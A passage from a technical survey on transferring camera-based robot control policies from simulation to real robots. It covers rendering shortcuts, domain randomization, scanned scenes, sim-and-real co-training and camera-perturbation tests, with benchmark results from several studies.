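where θ is the direction a side faces, φ is the direction of the lamp, both measured around the vertical axis, and B is the greatest brightness a side can reach. If φ never changes, the brightness of the visible sides indicates θ. In a real room with the lamp 30° further round, a policy that relied on this would misjudge the cube's rotation by 30°.

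If the wood pattern on a simulated table never moves, a policy can learn a shortcut by using the pattern as landmarks to judge where objects are. A policy trained without shadows may respond erratically when the gripper casts one over the cube, but this results from distribution shift rather than a shortcut.

*Adversarial Discriminative Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies* (Zhang, Leitner and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example of this fragility, a negative result that Tow and colleagues published in 2016 about policies trained in a crude simulator. Small shifts of the image, Gaussian noise or rescaled color channels made performance fall dramatically, even though the policy was still acting in the simulator. Performance fell further when the policy viewed the simulator's screen through a real camera. These results are from early policies and don't show how today's policies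 behave.

### Changing one visual factor at a time

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects in a two-dimensional game in which a character runs and jumps to the right. The game is far simpler than a robot task, but its designers could change one visual setting and keep everything else the same. Any difference in success between two settings must therefore come from the images, as in Song and colleagues' family of problems.

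The team trained a small convolutional network by reinforcement learning on single frames. They used 34 pairs of settings, each with one setting for training and one for testing, and did ten training runs per pair. The figures below are averages of the best success rate each run reached during training.

| What changed | Success, training setting | Success, changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Filters over the whole image (brightness, hue, noise and others) | 83% | 11% |
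| Added lights | 82% | 16% |
| Color of the level, from cyan to red | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Distracting figures | 81% | 56% |
| Appearance of the character | 76% | 60% |

Filters and lights hurt performance most, but the ranking depends on how strong the team made each change. One filter rotated every hue by 180°, which turns red into cyan, and another added noise with a standard deviation of 100. The success rate also overstates the damage. With filters, the agents seldom finished in time, but they still covered 78% of the required distance on average, compared with 88% without filters.

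In the background tests, agents trained on more varied backgrounds lost less of their success on new ones. Agents trained only on black lost 99% of their success when the background was purple, lime or indigo, while those trained on red, green and blue lost 19% on the same three colors. Agents trained on a single background picture lost 10% on another picture, and those trained on three pictures had no loss.

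An agent trained against a background that is always black may have learned to treat every pixel that isn't black as important. That rule fails when the whole background is purple. The black background isn't a shortcut in the strict sense, because it contains no information about when to jump. Cherepanov and colleagues showed that the images caused the failures, but they didn't determine which rule the agents had learned.

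### Which changes hurt large robot models

The network in that game was small and trained from scratch. Large vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return robot actions, start from networks pretrained on far more varied data. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten versions of such models on altered scenes from LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks in which some objects hardly moved. They changed the color, direction and highlights of the light, switched shadows on or off, and moved the outside camera. They also replaced the textures of the room and the table with others from a collection of 950, and added noise or blur to the finished images.

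| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Image noise | Lighting | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 19.3% | 4.4% | 25.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3% | 16.8% | 51.4% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1% | 59.7% | 76.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

Averaged over all ten, success fell by 62 percentage points when the camera moved, 40 with image noise, 30 with new lighting and 23 with new textures. Changing the arm's starting pose, which is not itself a visual factor, lowered success by 60 points. Moving the camera reduced success about twice as much as changing the lighting. A simulated camera that never moves is another regularity, and it determines where every object appears in the image.

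The wrist camera explains much of the resistance to lighting changes. Adding it to OpenVLA-OFT reduced the drop in performance under new lighting from 27 to 11 points. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the outside view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. Success fell almost to zero when they blacked out both views. They suggest that the close-up view changes less when the lighting changes.

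A model can lose little performance under new textures without having learned to recognize the target, because it may be reaching for a remembered position. Several models performed well with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target's position changed.

The benchmark that grew out of these tests has 10,030 variants. According to *DIVA* (2026), 1,142 of them change the lighting and 1,076 change the textures. Newer models have nearly solved the lighting tests. π0.5, the successor to π0, loses only 0.8 points on them, according to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports a model that succeeds in 98.3% of the lighting variants and 93.3% of the texture variants, but in 84.0% of those with image noise and 69.7% of those with a moved camera.

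Blur is now a more serious weakness than lighting. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. π0.5 kept 77% of its normal success with changed brightness or added shadows, but only 34% with motion blur or an out-of-focus lens. UniVLA kept 58% to 65% with noise, changed brightness or camera shake, but only 2% with motion blur. LIBERO's images are perfectly sharp, so they don't expose a policy to blur. The effect varies widely between models, and TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its success even at the strongest motion blur.

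LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR give very different results for π0.5 under changed lighting. LIBERO-Plus changes the lamps in the scene, whereas LIBERO-MOR changes the image after rendering, and neither bases its severity scale on measurements of real rooms. Both test only in simulation. Their rankings show which changes a model tolerates but don't measure how often a real camera will produce them.

### Domain randomization, step by step

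Domain randomization breaks these regularities on purpose. The procedure is short:

1. Draw a setting ξ at random: textures, lamp positions, colors, camera pose.
2. Render an episode with that setting, but keep the task and the correct actions the same.
3. Train the policy on the result, then draw a new setting.

The policy thus minimizes its average loss over all settings,

E_ξ [ loss(π, ξ) ]

and a cue that works in only a few of them no longer pays. In the shading example, suppose the lamp's direction varies evenly over a 90° arc. The brightness of one side of the cube then gives its rotation with a typical error of 26°, and the policy does better to use the edges. It could still use shading if it first worked out the lamp's direction from the shadows, but that method would also work in a real room.

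*Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation* (Garcia, Strudel and colleagues, 2023) gives a complete set of ranges for a robot arm with two color cameras.

| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Textures of robot, table, wall and floor | 1,203 realistic materials |
| Lamp position | 1 to 3 m from the workspace, over a 90° arc, 18° to 72° from the vertical |
| Strength of ambient, diffuse and specular light | 0 to 0.6, around a normal value of 0.3 |
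| Object colors, on scales from 0 to 1 | Hue ±0.05, saturation and brightness ±0.1 |
| Camera | Position ±10 cm, angle ±0.05 radians (about 3°), field of view ±1° |
| Finished image | Brightness ±0.12, contrast and saturation between half and one and a half times normal, shifts of up to 4 pixels |

How often to randomize a simulated setting depends on how often it changes in reality. Lamps and tables in a real room don't move during a grasp, so it makes sense to change them only between episodes. If they changed with every frame, a policy that compares successive frames would learn to rely less on the comparison. Sensor noise does change with every frame, so it makes sense to redraw it each time.

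### Choosing the ranges

Testing each range on a real robot would mean training a new policy every time, so Garcia and colleagues used a proxy task instead. They trained a network on simulated images to estimate the positions of three colored cubes relative to the gripper, then measured its error on 250 real photographs with known cube positions. They tuned each kind of variation separately and then combined them.

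With 20,000 simulated images and no variation, the average error was 7.55 cm. Altering only the finished images reduced it to 6.92 cm, while varying the textures reduced it to 2.52 cm. Varying the lighting too did not reduce it further (2.66 cm). Varying object colors as well reduced the error to 1.62 cm, adding camera variation reduced it to 1.33 cm, and also altering the finished images reduced it to 0.95 cm. With 100,000 images, the error was 0.48 cm.

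Varying object color too much made the network confuse one cube with another, and varying camera position too much also increased the error. An engineer training a robot to pick up a red cube therefore can't vary the cube's color so much that it becomes blue.

The team then trained policies for seven tasks, from stacking cubes to straightening a rope, and ran each 20 times on a real UR5 arm.

| Variation in training | Successes on the robot |
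|---|---|
| Finished image only | 0 of 140 |
| + textures | 79 of 140 |
| + lighting and object colors | 98 of 140 |
| + camera | 125 of 140 |

The published average for the last row is 93%, but the individual task results average 89%. The order of the results matches the proxy task, which supports the method, although four sets of policies are a small sample. Lighting and object colors were introduced together, so the robot tests don't show what lighting contributed. They also don't show whether the first set of policies failed because of shortcuts or because every real image was unfamiliar.

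### Humanoids that use only color cameras

The most demanding recent transfers involve humanoid robots that receive no depth data. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a Unitree G1 to open doors and walk through them. A student policy learned from a teacher with privileged state and then improved through reinforcement learning. The policy succeeded 83% of the time on unseen real doors, compared with 80% for experts operating the same robot remotely and 60% for beginners.

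The team gave the simulated doors random materials and used 5,233 different dome lights, which are images wrapped around the whole scene to light it. It did not try to copy any real building. The renderer ran in a fast mode with motion blur and automatic white balance on.

To find out what the variation contributed, the team removed parts of it and tested each policy on new simulated doors. The figures are averages over three types of door.

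| Surfaces in training | Fixed lighting | Varied lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gray | 12% | Not tested |
| Random solid colors | Not tested | 68% |
| A tenth of the materials | 62% | 78% |
| All the materials | 69% | 84% |

Varied lighting added about 15 points with either set of materials. The first tenth of the materials gave most of the full set's benefit.

Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025), in *VIRAL*, had the same kind of robot walk back and forth between two tables, putting down one object and picking up another each time. It succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive real trials, while an expert operator succeeded every time and a beginner 73% of the time. The team varied materials, dome lights, camera pose, image quality and camera delay during training. In simulation, a policy trained without any of this variation had 65% of the full policy's success rate. Leaving out only the variation in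 materials, lighting or camera pose also lowered the success rate.

Lack of variation in training reduced success much less in *VIRAL* than in the door experiment, where success fell by six-sevenths. This may be because *VIRAL* used DINOv3, a powerful pretrained image network, but the tasks and tests also differed. Both comparisons are also biased toward the policies trained with full variation, because the simulated test scenes varied in the same ways as their training scenes.

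Ablations on real robots are rarer and smaller. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) found that a low-cost arm grasped real cubes more often when its simulated training had varied the camera, lighting, cube color and table height all together. *AffordSim* (2026) tested factors separately by having an arm put a banana on a plate, with ten trials for each of four kinds of policy. Policies trained with full variation succeeded in 12 of 40 trials. Successes fell to 11 without varied lighting, 7 without replaced backgrounds, and 2 without varied object positions. Only the drop to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

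### Rendering from a scan of the real place

The opposite strategy is to make the simulator's images resemble one room. In *NeRF2Real*, Byravan, Humplik and colleagues (2022) filmed a room with a phone for five to six minutes and used about 1,000 of the frames to train a neural radiance field, a network that predicts the color and density at every point in space. A program can use these predictions to compute the view from any position. The team also extracted the shapes of the furniture and put them into a physics simulator. In this simulation, a small humanoid robot learned to walk to three targets using images of at most 60 by 80 pixels.

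In the real room, the robot reached its target in 47 of 54 episodes, or 87%, compared with 86% in simulation. With images of 30 by 40 pixels, it succeeded in 37 of 54. The gap was larger when the robot had to push a ball into a corner. With the ball starting in the middle, the success rate was 99% in simulation but 78% in the real room. Contact between robot, ball and wall probably accounts for much of the difference.

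A scan removes several of the artifacts described above because it captures the floor's real stains, the walls' real colors and the reflections that reached the phone. But it also fixes them as they were on the day of filming. The lamps can't move, and the policy learns to navigate only that room. When the team rearranged the furniture, the robot still walked steadily but could head in the wrong direction.

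Scanning also adds its own artifacts. The phone footage didn't cover the ceiling properly, so the team had to limit how far the robot could tilt its head back. The program drew the ball and the robot's arms with an ordinary renderer and pasted them over the scanned image, so in simulation a ball behind a chair would have appeared in front of it.

The most damaging mismatch was between cameras, because a scan reproduces the colors and brightness of the phone that filmed it, not those of the robot's camera. Byravan and colleagues varied brightness, contrast and color during training, but they still had to manually adjust the gain, which controls how strongly the robot's camera amplifies its signal. At the chosen setting of 50, the robot succeeded in 4 of 5 trials from a fixed starting point. At 90 and 128, which make the image brighter, it walked in a small circle and never succeeded. At 10,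 it reached the target in 4 trials but hit obstacles on the way in all but one. The room, robot and policy were the same in every trial, so the change in gain is the likely cause. The circling looks more like a response to unfamiliar images than a shortcut, since a brighter image doesn't indicate a different target.

Gaussian splatting, a newer technique, represents the scene as a cloud of small colored blobs that a program can draw quickly. It inherits the same color problem. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, corrected it by photographing the scene with the robot's fixed cameras, rendering the same views from the scan, and fitting a formula that turns each scanned color value p into the camera's value:

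f(p) = f₀ + f₁p + f₂p²

The coefficients f₀, f₁ and f₂ are those that make the two sets of pixels as similar as possible.

The team trained its policies entirely on real demonstrations and used the scans to test whether success in the scanned simulator would predict success on the robot. Without the color correction, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.81 for packing a toy, 0.71 for threading a rope through a clip and 0.53 for pushing a T-shaped block. With the correction, it rose to 0.94, 0.90 and 0.92. In the pushing task, the robot pushed the block differently when the colors were wrong. Only the colors differed between the two simulators, so this is good evidence that a color difference between cameras is enough to change what a policy does.

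### Does variety make realism unnecessary?

Domain randomization trains a policy on varied simulated images in the hope that the real room will fall within the range of variations the policy has learned to handle. If it does, the simulated images don't need to be realistic.

The best evidence that this dependence comes from a lack of variety in the training images is that real images can cause it too. Garcia and colleagues trained one cube-stacking policy on 150 real demonstrations at one unchanging table and another on 2,000 simulated demonstrations with varied scenes. Both succeeded in all 20 trials in the usual setting. With a patterned cloth on the table, the policy trained in simulation still succeeded in all 20, while the one trained on real images succeeded once. Under colored lights the two were close, with 16 and 14 successes. The policy trained in simulation also had many more demonstrations,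 but adding real demonstrations from the same table would not have added any variety in tablecloths.

Policies also need visual variety when they train in realistic scans. *VLK* (2026) trained a humanoid in reconstructions of real places and tested it in a simulated laboratory with changing lights and camera positions. The humanoid completed 41% of its walks when trained without any variation, 48% with only the camera varied, 87% with only the lighting varied, and 90% with both varied.

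Other results count against the strong form of the claim. In the three-cube proxy task, realistic materials gave much smaller errors than computer-generated checkers, gradients and plain colors. With varied lighting, the door-opening policy did 16 points better with realistic materials than with solid colors. But neither comparison isolates the effect of realism, because the realistic materials were also more varied, and the simulated doors in the test also had realistic materials.

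Even the teams that relied on variety matched their simulated cameras to the real ones. Xue, Ben and colleagues set the simulated camera's focal length to the manufacturer's figures and aligned its position with the real camera's before varying it slightly. Garcia's team also calibrated its cameras. Colors and textures can vary widely because the correct action doesn't depend on them, but a misplaced camera changes where the cube appears, and the policy has to locate the cube to within about a centimeter.

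The banana task in *AffordSim* comes closest to a direct test on a real robot. Policies trained against a reconstruction of the real background succeeded in 12 of 40 trials, and policies trained against random textures succeeded in 10, with positions and lighting varied in both cases. A difference of two trials is well within chance, so the reconstruction may have helped modestly or not at all.

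## Is it harmful if a policy can tell simulated images from real ones?

An engineer who can add a few real demonstrations to the simulated ones no longer has to rely on varied rendering alone to cover how the real room looks. However, the network then trains on both kinds of image and can learn to tell them apart by almost any rendering artifact. An older line of work treats this ability as a fault, on the reasoning that if a network computes the same features from a simulated cube and a real one, what it learned in simulation also applies on the robot.

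### Training an encoder to defeat a classifier

Zhang and colleagues, who also described Tow and colleagues' early failure, built a transfer method on this idea. Their Baxter robot had to reach for a blue cuboid among other objects. A perception network estimated the cuboid's position from a color image, and a control network turned that position and the arm's joint angles into movements. The perception network consisted of an encoder, which reduced the image to 256 features, and a regressor, which turned the features into a position. The method, adversarial discriminative transfer, has four steps:

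1. Train an encoder and a regressor on simulated images with known cuboid positions, then freeze this encoder, E_s.
2. Copy it to make a second encoder, E_r, for real images.
3. Train a classifier D, called the discriminator, to tell E_s's features of simulated images from E_r's features of real ones.
4. Adjust E_r until D mistakes its features for simulated ones, and at the same time train E_r and its regressor on a few real images with known positions.

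Steps 3 and 4 run side by side. If D(·) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to "simulated", the two adversarial losses are

discriminator loss = −½ × average of [ ln D(E_s(simulated image)) + ln(1 − D(E_r(real image))) ]

encoder loss = −average of ln D(E_r(real image))

The network trained on only 3,000 simulated images estimated real positions with an error of 47.1 cm. Adversarial training without known real positions left a median error of at least 16.7 cm. With 48 known positions, it reduced the error from 28.0 cm to 4.2 cm or less. With 93 known positions and 186 unlabeled real images, the error was 2.7 cm. Ordinary training with twice as many known positions had about the same error, 2.8 cm. After further joint training of both networks, the arm reached the cuboid in 44 of 45 attempts, even among unfamiliar objects.

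The method probably needs some known positions because the discriminator compares whole collections of features, without checking whether a real cuboid on the left gets the same features as a simulated cuboid on the left.

The features of simulated and real images never became identical, either. Zhang and colleagues used a feedback controller to hold the discriminator's loss near a chosen value, and values between 0.26 and 0.30 gave the smallest errors. A discriminator that could only guess would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A loss of 0.28 means that it typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 76%, so the features in the most accurate networks still clearly indicated whether an image was simulated or real.

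### Pushing a block with simulated and real demonstrations

Co-training means training one policy on simulated and real demonstrations together. In its plain form, nothing pushes the features to match. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, studied it on a single task, in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a target position and angle. The policy received color images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera. It was a diffusion policy, a diffusion model that produces actions instead of images. A person steered the arm for the real demonstrations, and a planning program generated the simulated ones. The training loss was

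loss = α × (loss on real demonstrations) + (1 − α) × (loss on simulated demonstrations)

where α is the share of real data. The team evaluated over 40 policies in more than 800 real trials, and 200 more in over 40,000 simulated trials.

With 10 real demonstrations, a policy trained on real data alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the best co-trained policy succeeded in 14. With 50, real data alone led to 10 successes and the best co-trained policy had 19. With 150, real data alone was enough to succeed in all 20. The co-trained results are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of several mixtures tested on the same 20 starting positions. But with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture beat real data alone.

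### What the probes found

Wei and colleagues then checked whether their co-trained policies distinguished simulation from reality. They used small classifiers, called probes, to try to predict from a policy's internal activity whether its input came from the simulator or the real robot.

| Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | α | Probe accuracy, image features | Probe accuracy, last layer |
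|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 0.75 | 100% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.75 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 500 | 0.75 | 100% | 84% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.005 | 100% | 93% |

Perfect accuracy at the image features is unsurprising, because the real images had natural light and shadows and the simulated ones did not. The accuracy at the last layer is more informative. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so the policies had kept much of the information that distinguishes real images from simulated ones almost until they produced an action.

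A probe shows that a policy's layers contain information without showing that the policy uses it. The planner and the person also pushed the block in different styles, so the probe might have distinguished simulated images from real ones at the last layer only because that layer was about to produce an action in one style or the other.

Another experiment changed the images and the physics separately. The team replaced the real robot with a second simulator that had warm light, shadows and different physics, and a person steered the simulated robot to record demonstrations. They trained policies on 50 of these demonstrations and 2,000 from the original simulator, then tested the policies in the second simulator.

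When the team made the two simulators' images match perfectly but left the physics different, success fell slightly. Adding a label to the input that identified each example's simulator made up the loss. When the physics was the same in both simulators, matching the images improved success. These results are better evidence than the probes because they show that removing the visual difference hurts only when the physics differs.

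These results don't justify making renders worse. Larger visual differences, such as a rotated camera, generally lowered success, and perfectly matched images lowered it only slightly. Matching the physics raised success by 15.5%. The images could match perfectly only because both worlds were simulated. Real photographs would probably still carry invisible processing traces that a network could use to identify them.

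### Why the same scene can require different actions

In the original simulator, the block stopped as soon as the pusher did. Suppose the block slides another 2 cm on the real table. To move it 10 cm, the arm must push 10 cm in the simulator but only 8 cm in reality.

Suppose the simulated and real images are indistinguishable and half the training examples come from each setting. A policy trained to minimize squared error then pushes the block 9 cm, the average of the 10 cm needed in simulation and the 8 cm needed on the real table, so the real block overshoots by 1 cm. A diffusion policy can reproduce both distances instead of averaging them, so about half of its pushes on the real table overshoot by 2 cm, more than the 1.5 cm error Wei and colleagues allowed in their simulated trials. A policy that can identify the real table can push 8 cm every time.

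Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, derive the general rule. For an observation o, the prediction with the lowest squared error is

a(o) = r(o) × a_real(o) + (1 − r(o)) × a_sim(o)

r(o) = α × p_real(o) / [ α × p_real(o) + (1 − α) × p_sim(o) ]

Here a_real and a_sim are the average correct actions in the real world and in simulation, and p_real and p_sim indicate how common the observation is in each. If an artifact appears in every simulated image and in no real one, then for a real image p_sim is zero, r is 1, and the policy outputs a_real. If simulated and real images match perfectly, r equals α and the policy outputs a mix of a_real and a_sim.

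The artifact is therefore not a shortcut in this case, because its absence still indicates real physics on the robot.

Taken literally, r = 1 would also make the simulated demonstrations useless. They help because a network responds similarly to similar images and can draw on simulation where real examples are missing. To check this, Wei and colleagues found the three most similar training examples for each short sequence of actions on the real robot. Most were real, with simulated ones in between, even though the training data contained ten times as many simulated demonstrations. In the experiments where a second simulator stood in for the real world, their fitted formula implies that doubling the simulated data reduces the squared error of the actions by about 18%, and doubling the stand-in's data reduces it by about 33%.

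### Shared features with a separate label

Matching simulated and real features can still help where the physics barely differs. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, used optimal transport, which pairs simulated with real examples so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. That difference includes the arm's pose as well as the image features, so the method tends to pair images from the same stage of the task. It can also leave an example unpaired. Training then makes the features of each pair more similar.

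Cheng and colleagues' method raised average success from 10% with plain co-training to 40% on three real tasks, with starting positions or textures absent from the real demonstrations. They limit the method to visual differences and to slow tasks in which the robot grasps the object, which excludes pushing a loose block.

*HyperSim* (2026) also takes the older view of plain co-training, that it encourages features that are the same in both worlds. Lei and colleagues' measurements support only part of this description. They co-trained small policies to fit a nut onto a peg, hang up a mug and put a mug away, with 50 demonstrations from the target world and about 3,000 simulated ones per task. With suitable mixtures, the features from the two worlds moved close together, but a probe still distinguished them with almost 100% accuracy.

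Success was mostly higher when the features of the two kinds of images were closer. In a test with two simulators, average success fell from 52% to 47% when the team trained the features to be easier to tell apart. But when the simulators looked alike and differed only in physics, success on two of the three tasks was lower than when they differed in both appearance and physics. This result agrees with the pushing experiments and extends them to tasks with grasping.

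Lei and colleagues then compared several additions to co-training on a real arm. They tried three values of α for each task, with 30 trials per value. The first column shows results for the best α on each task, and the second shows results for all trials combined, which avoids the bias of choosing the best value afterward.

| Training | Successes, best α per task | Successes, all three values of α |
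|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 25 of 90 | Not applicable |
| Plain co-training | 46 of 90 | 104 of 270 |
| With optimal transport | 43 of 90 | 105 of 270 |
| With a discriminator | 43 of 90 | 103 of 270 |
| With a label | 46 of 90 | 109 of 270 |
| With a discriminator and a label | 56 of 90 | 141 of 270 |
| With both, and blended output | 63 of 90 | 147 of 270 |

Combining a discriminator with a label clearly helped, although neither made much difference alone. The combined method attaches the label separately and uses the discriminator to make the remaining features of simulated and real images alike, so the policy can use what it learns about the scene in both settings and still adapt its actions to each. The optimal transport experiment omitted Cheng and colleagues' procedure for selecting similar demonstrations, so it is not a full test of their method.

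The blended version averages the policy's outputs with the label given and with it left blank, which draws more on what simulation and reality have in common. Wei and colleagues had tried the reverse, exaggerating the label's effect, and found no improvement over plain co-training.

Giving the discriminator too much influence can hurt the policy. In another test, Lei and colleagues gave its loss ten times the weight of a moderate setting. This suppressed the information about the world, and closer features between simulated and real images were then associated with lower success.

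A later method avoids the conflict by limiting what the policy learns from simulation. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) returned to the two-simulator pushing data. A diffusion policy determines the broad motion while the actions are still very noisy and the details later. The team therefore trained on the original simulator's actions only at high noise levels, where they look like the stand-in's actions, and used the stand-in's demonstrations to teach the details. The policy succeeded in 87.0% of trials with one noise threshold for the whole dataset and 93.5% with a separate threshold for each example, both better than the best co-trained policy. Using the simulated actions for the details as well did not improve success further, as expected if the contact physics differs. The method does not yet address differences between the images.

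### Do larger policies behave the same way?

Co-training also helps much larger models. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0.5 on 20 to 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations for each of four tabletop tasks. Average success on the robot rose from 9.1% with real data alone to 40.0% with co-training for OpenVLA, and from 26.7% to 45.9% for π0.5. On the pick-and-place task, where π0.5 already succeeded 71.9% of the time with real data alone, co-training brought no gain (68.8%).

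Reinforcement learning in the simulator then raised the average success rates to 64.0% and 66.1%. The team kept a loss on the real demonstrations during this stage to keep the policy from drifting toward behavior that works only in simulation. These results don't show whether large models benefit from distinguishing simulated images from real ones. The evidence that this helps comes from small policies, and pretraining on real images could change how a large model separates the two.

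### When the artifact stops being a useful label

If the training data contains no real demonstrations, α is zero and so is r. The policy then has only simulated actions to choose from, whatever the image looks like. Wei and colleagues found that success dropped almost abruptly as the share of real data approached zero. In Shi and colleagues' pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded in only 10.9% of real trials after training in simulation with heavily varied textures. Unfamiliar images could explain much of both results, so neither result measures the value of the label itself. A policy can still transfer without real demonstrations if its simulated training is varied enough, as the door-opening humanoid showed.

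The formula suggests that real images that happen to look simulated should also cause trouble, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. Suppose a co-trained policy tells real images from simulated ones by their shadows and sensor grain, and someone then installs diffuse lamps and a camera with strong noise reduction. The new, cleaner images resemble the simulated ones, so r falls toward zero. The policy then pushes the block 10 cm instead of 8, and the robot misses. Adding a depth repair model to a policy co-trained on raw real depth and perfect simulated depth could have the same effect.

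An explicit label for simulated or real input should reduce this risk, because the engineer can set it to "real" no matter what the camera images look like. It may not remove the risk, because the training images also show whether they are simulated or real, and the policy could rely on them instead of the label.

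## How can one test what a policy relies on before it controls a real robot?

An engineer can't tell from a policy's success rate in simulation whether it finds the cube by its outline, its shadow or a rendering artifact. Much of this can be learned before the policy runs on a real robot, by changing its inputs, examining its internal activity and giving it recorded real images. The simulated tests come first because they take little effort and can rule out a policy early.

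### Change one sensor property at a time

The simplest test is to run the policy twice in the same simulated scenes and change only one property of the images, as in KAGE-Bench's game. The starting positions, the physics and any random numbers that the policy draws stay the same.

| Property | How to change it alone | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Holes | Delete the same number of depth pixels on the cube or only in the background | Failure with background holes points to unfamiliar images, because the cube's distances are intact |
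| Blur | Blur the finished image as much as the real lens does | Failure while the outline is still clear means the policy needs sharper edges than the camera delivers |
| Resampling | Shrink one large image by averaging blocks of pixels or by keeping each block's center pixel | A difference in actions comes from fine pixel patterns |
| Shadows | Shift the shadow by 3 cm and leave the cube in place | A gripper that follows the shadow is using it to locate the cube |
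| Anti-aliasing | Render the same moment with it off, with it on, and with it on after extra frames | A difference between the last two comes from ghosts of earlier frames |
| Compression | Save the same image as a JPEG at several qualities | Failure at high quality means the policy responds to detail that a person would overlook |

Small mistakes can change a second property. If the engineer kept the top-left pixel of each 5 by 5 block instead of the center one, the image would shift by two-fifths of a pixel. At 3.1 mm per pixel, that could move the grasp by more than a millimeter.

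Using the same scenes for both conditions makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose a policy succeeds in 160 of 200 scenes with the original images and 151 with blurred ones. If the two conditions used unrelated sets of scenes, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than a quarter of the time. With identical scenes, the engineer can count only those in which the outcome changed. If blur turned 12 successes into failures and 3 failures into successes, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 3.5% of the time. Running the policy twice on the unchanged images shows how often outcomes change without blur.

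The right sample size depends on the question. Rasool and colleagues compared kinds of training, so they counted each training run, not each episode, as one observation. An engineer who plans to deploy one trained policy should test that policy in many episodes, because a policy from another training run may have learned different cues.

There is some evidence that such tests predict how a policy behaves on a real robot. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts by three large robot models, with changes such as blur, new lighting or moved objects. Progress on the tasks in simulation correlated strongly with progress on real robots. But these models had learned from real images, so the result may not hold for policies trained in simulation. Such tests also miss any property that nobody thinks to change, and any failure that requires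 two flaws at once.

### Remove something from one camera's view

An engineer can test which parts of an image a policy needs by removing them from one camera's view while the physics continues. Suh, Han and colleagues did this in *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) with π0.5 and GR00T, a similar model from NVIDIA, on simulated tasks from LIBERO. Both models used a scene camera and a wrist camera. The team trained each model with and without proprioception, which here means the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

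They first replaced one camera's image with a black one, or froze it so that the policy kept receiving the same picture. The table shows the results for π0.5 with proprioception. Each row covers 150 attempts, with the fault present from the start.

| Camera fault | Success | Moved another object | Sustained force above 100 N | Exceeded a joint's speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
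| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

Frozen images made the robot move much more violently than black images did. When the wrist camera's image was frozen, the direction of the robot's commands was almost normal for the first 20 steps, but by steps 50 to 79 it was unrelated to the normal direction. A likely reason is that the arm kept moving toward an object that never got closer in the picture.

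Black images caused more drops when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed. In these cases, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of attempts without proprioception and 4.0% with it.

The team also made the renderer leave out parts of the robot, or all the objects, in one view. They stayed in the physics simulation, so an invisible gripper could still push a visible bowl.

| Removed from one view | π0.5 without proprioception | π0.5 with proprioception |
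|---|---|---|
| Scene camera: fingers | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Scene camera: arm and palm of the gripper | 18.7% | 63.3% |
| Scene camera: whole robot | 13.3% | 50.7% |
| Scene camera: objects | 36.0% | 42.0% |
| Wrist camera: fingers | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| Wrist camera: whole robot | 6.7% | 49.3% |
| Wrist camera: objects | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Both versions of π0.5 used the image of the robot itself, and proprioception partly made up for it when the robot was not visible. A simulated arm that looks different from the real one, for example because it has no cables, could therefore matter as much as a wrongly colored cube. Proprioception could not replace the wrist camera's view of the objects, even though the scene camera still showed them.

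The comparison runs also provide a small test of shadows, because the runs for the robot deletions had no shadows and the runs for the object deletions did. Success was between 93% and 99% in all of them, so the models didn't need shadows for these tasks.

On a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, π0.5 with proprioception succeeded in all ten normal trials. It succeeded in nine when the scene camera's image was black, five when that image was frozen, and none when the wrist camera's image was either black or frozen. In two of the nine successes, the arm touched something it shouldn't have, which would not show up in a success rate alone.

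### When the test itself confuses the policy

If a policy succeeds less often after content is deleted from its input, the drop can overstate how much it relied on that content, because its training included no black images or invisible grippers. Rasool and colleagues' test with blank depth images has the same problem.

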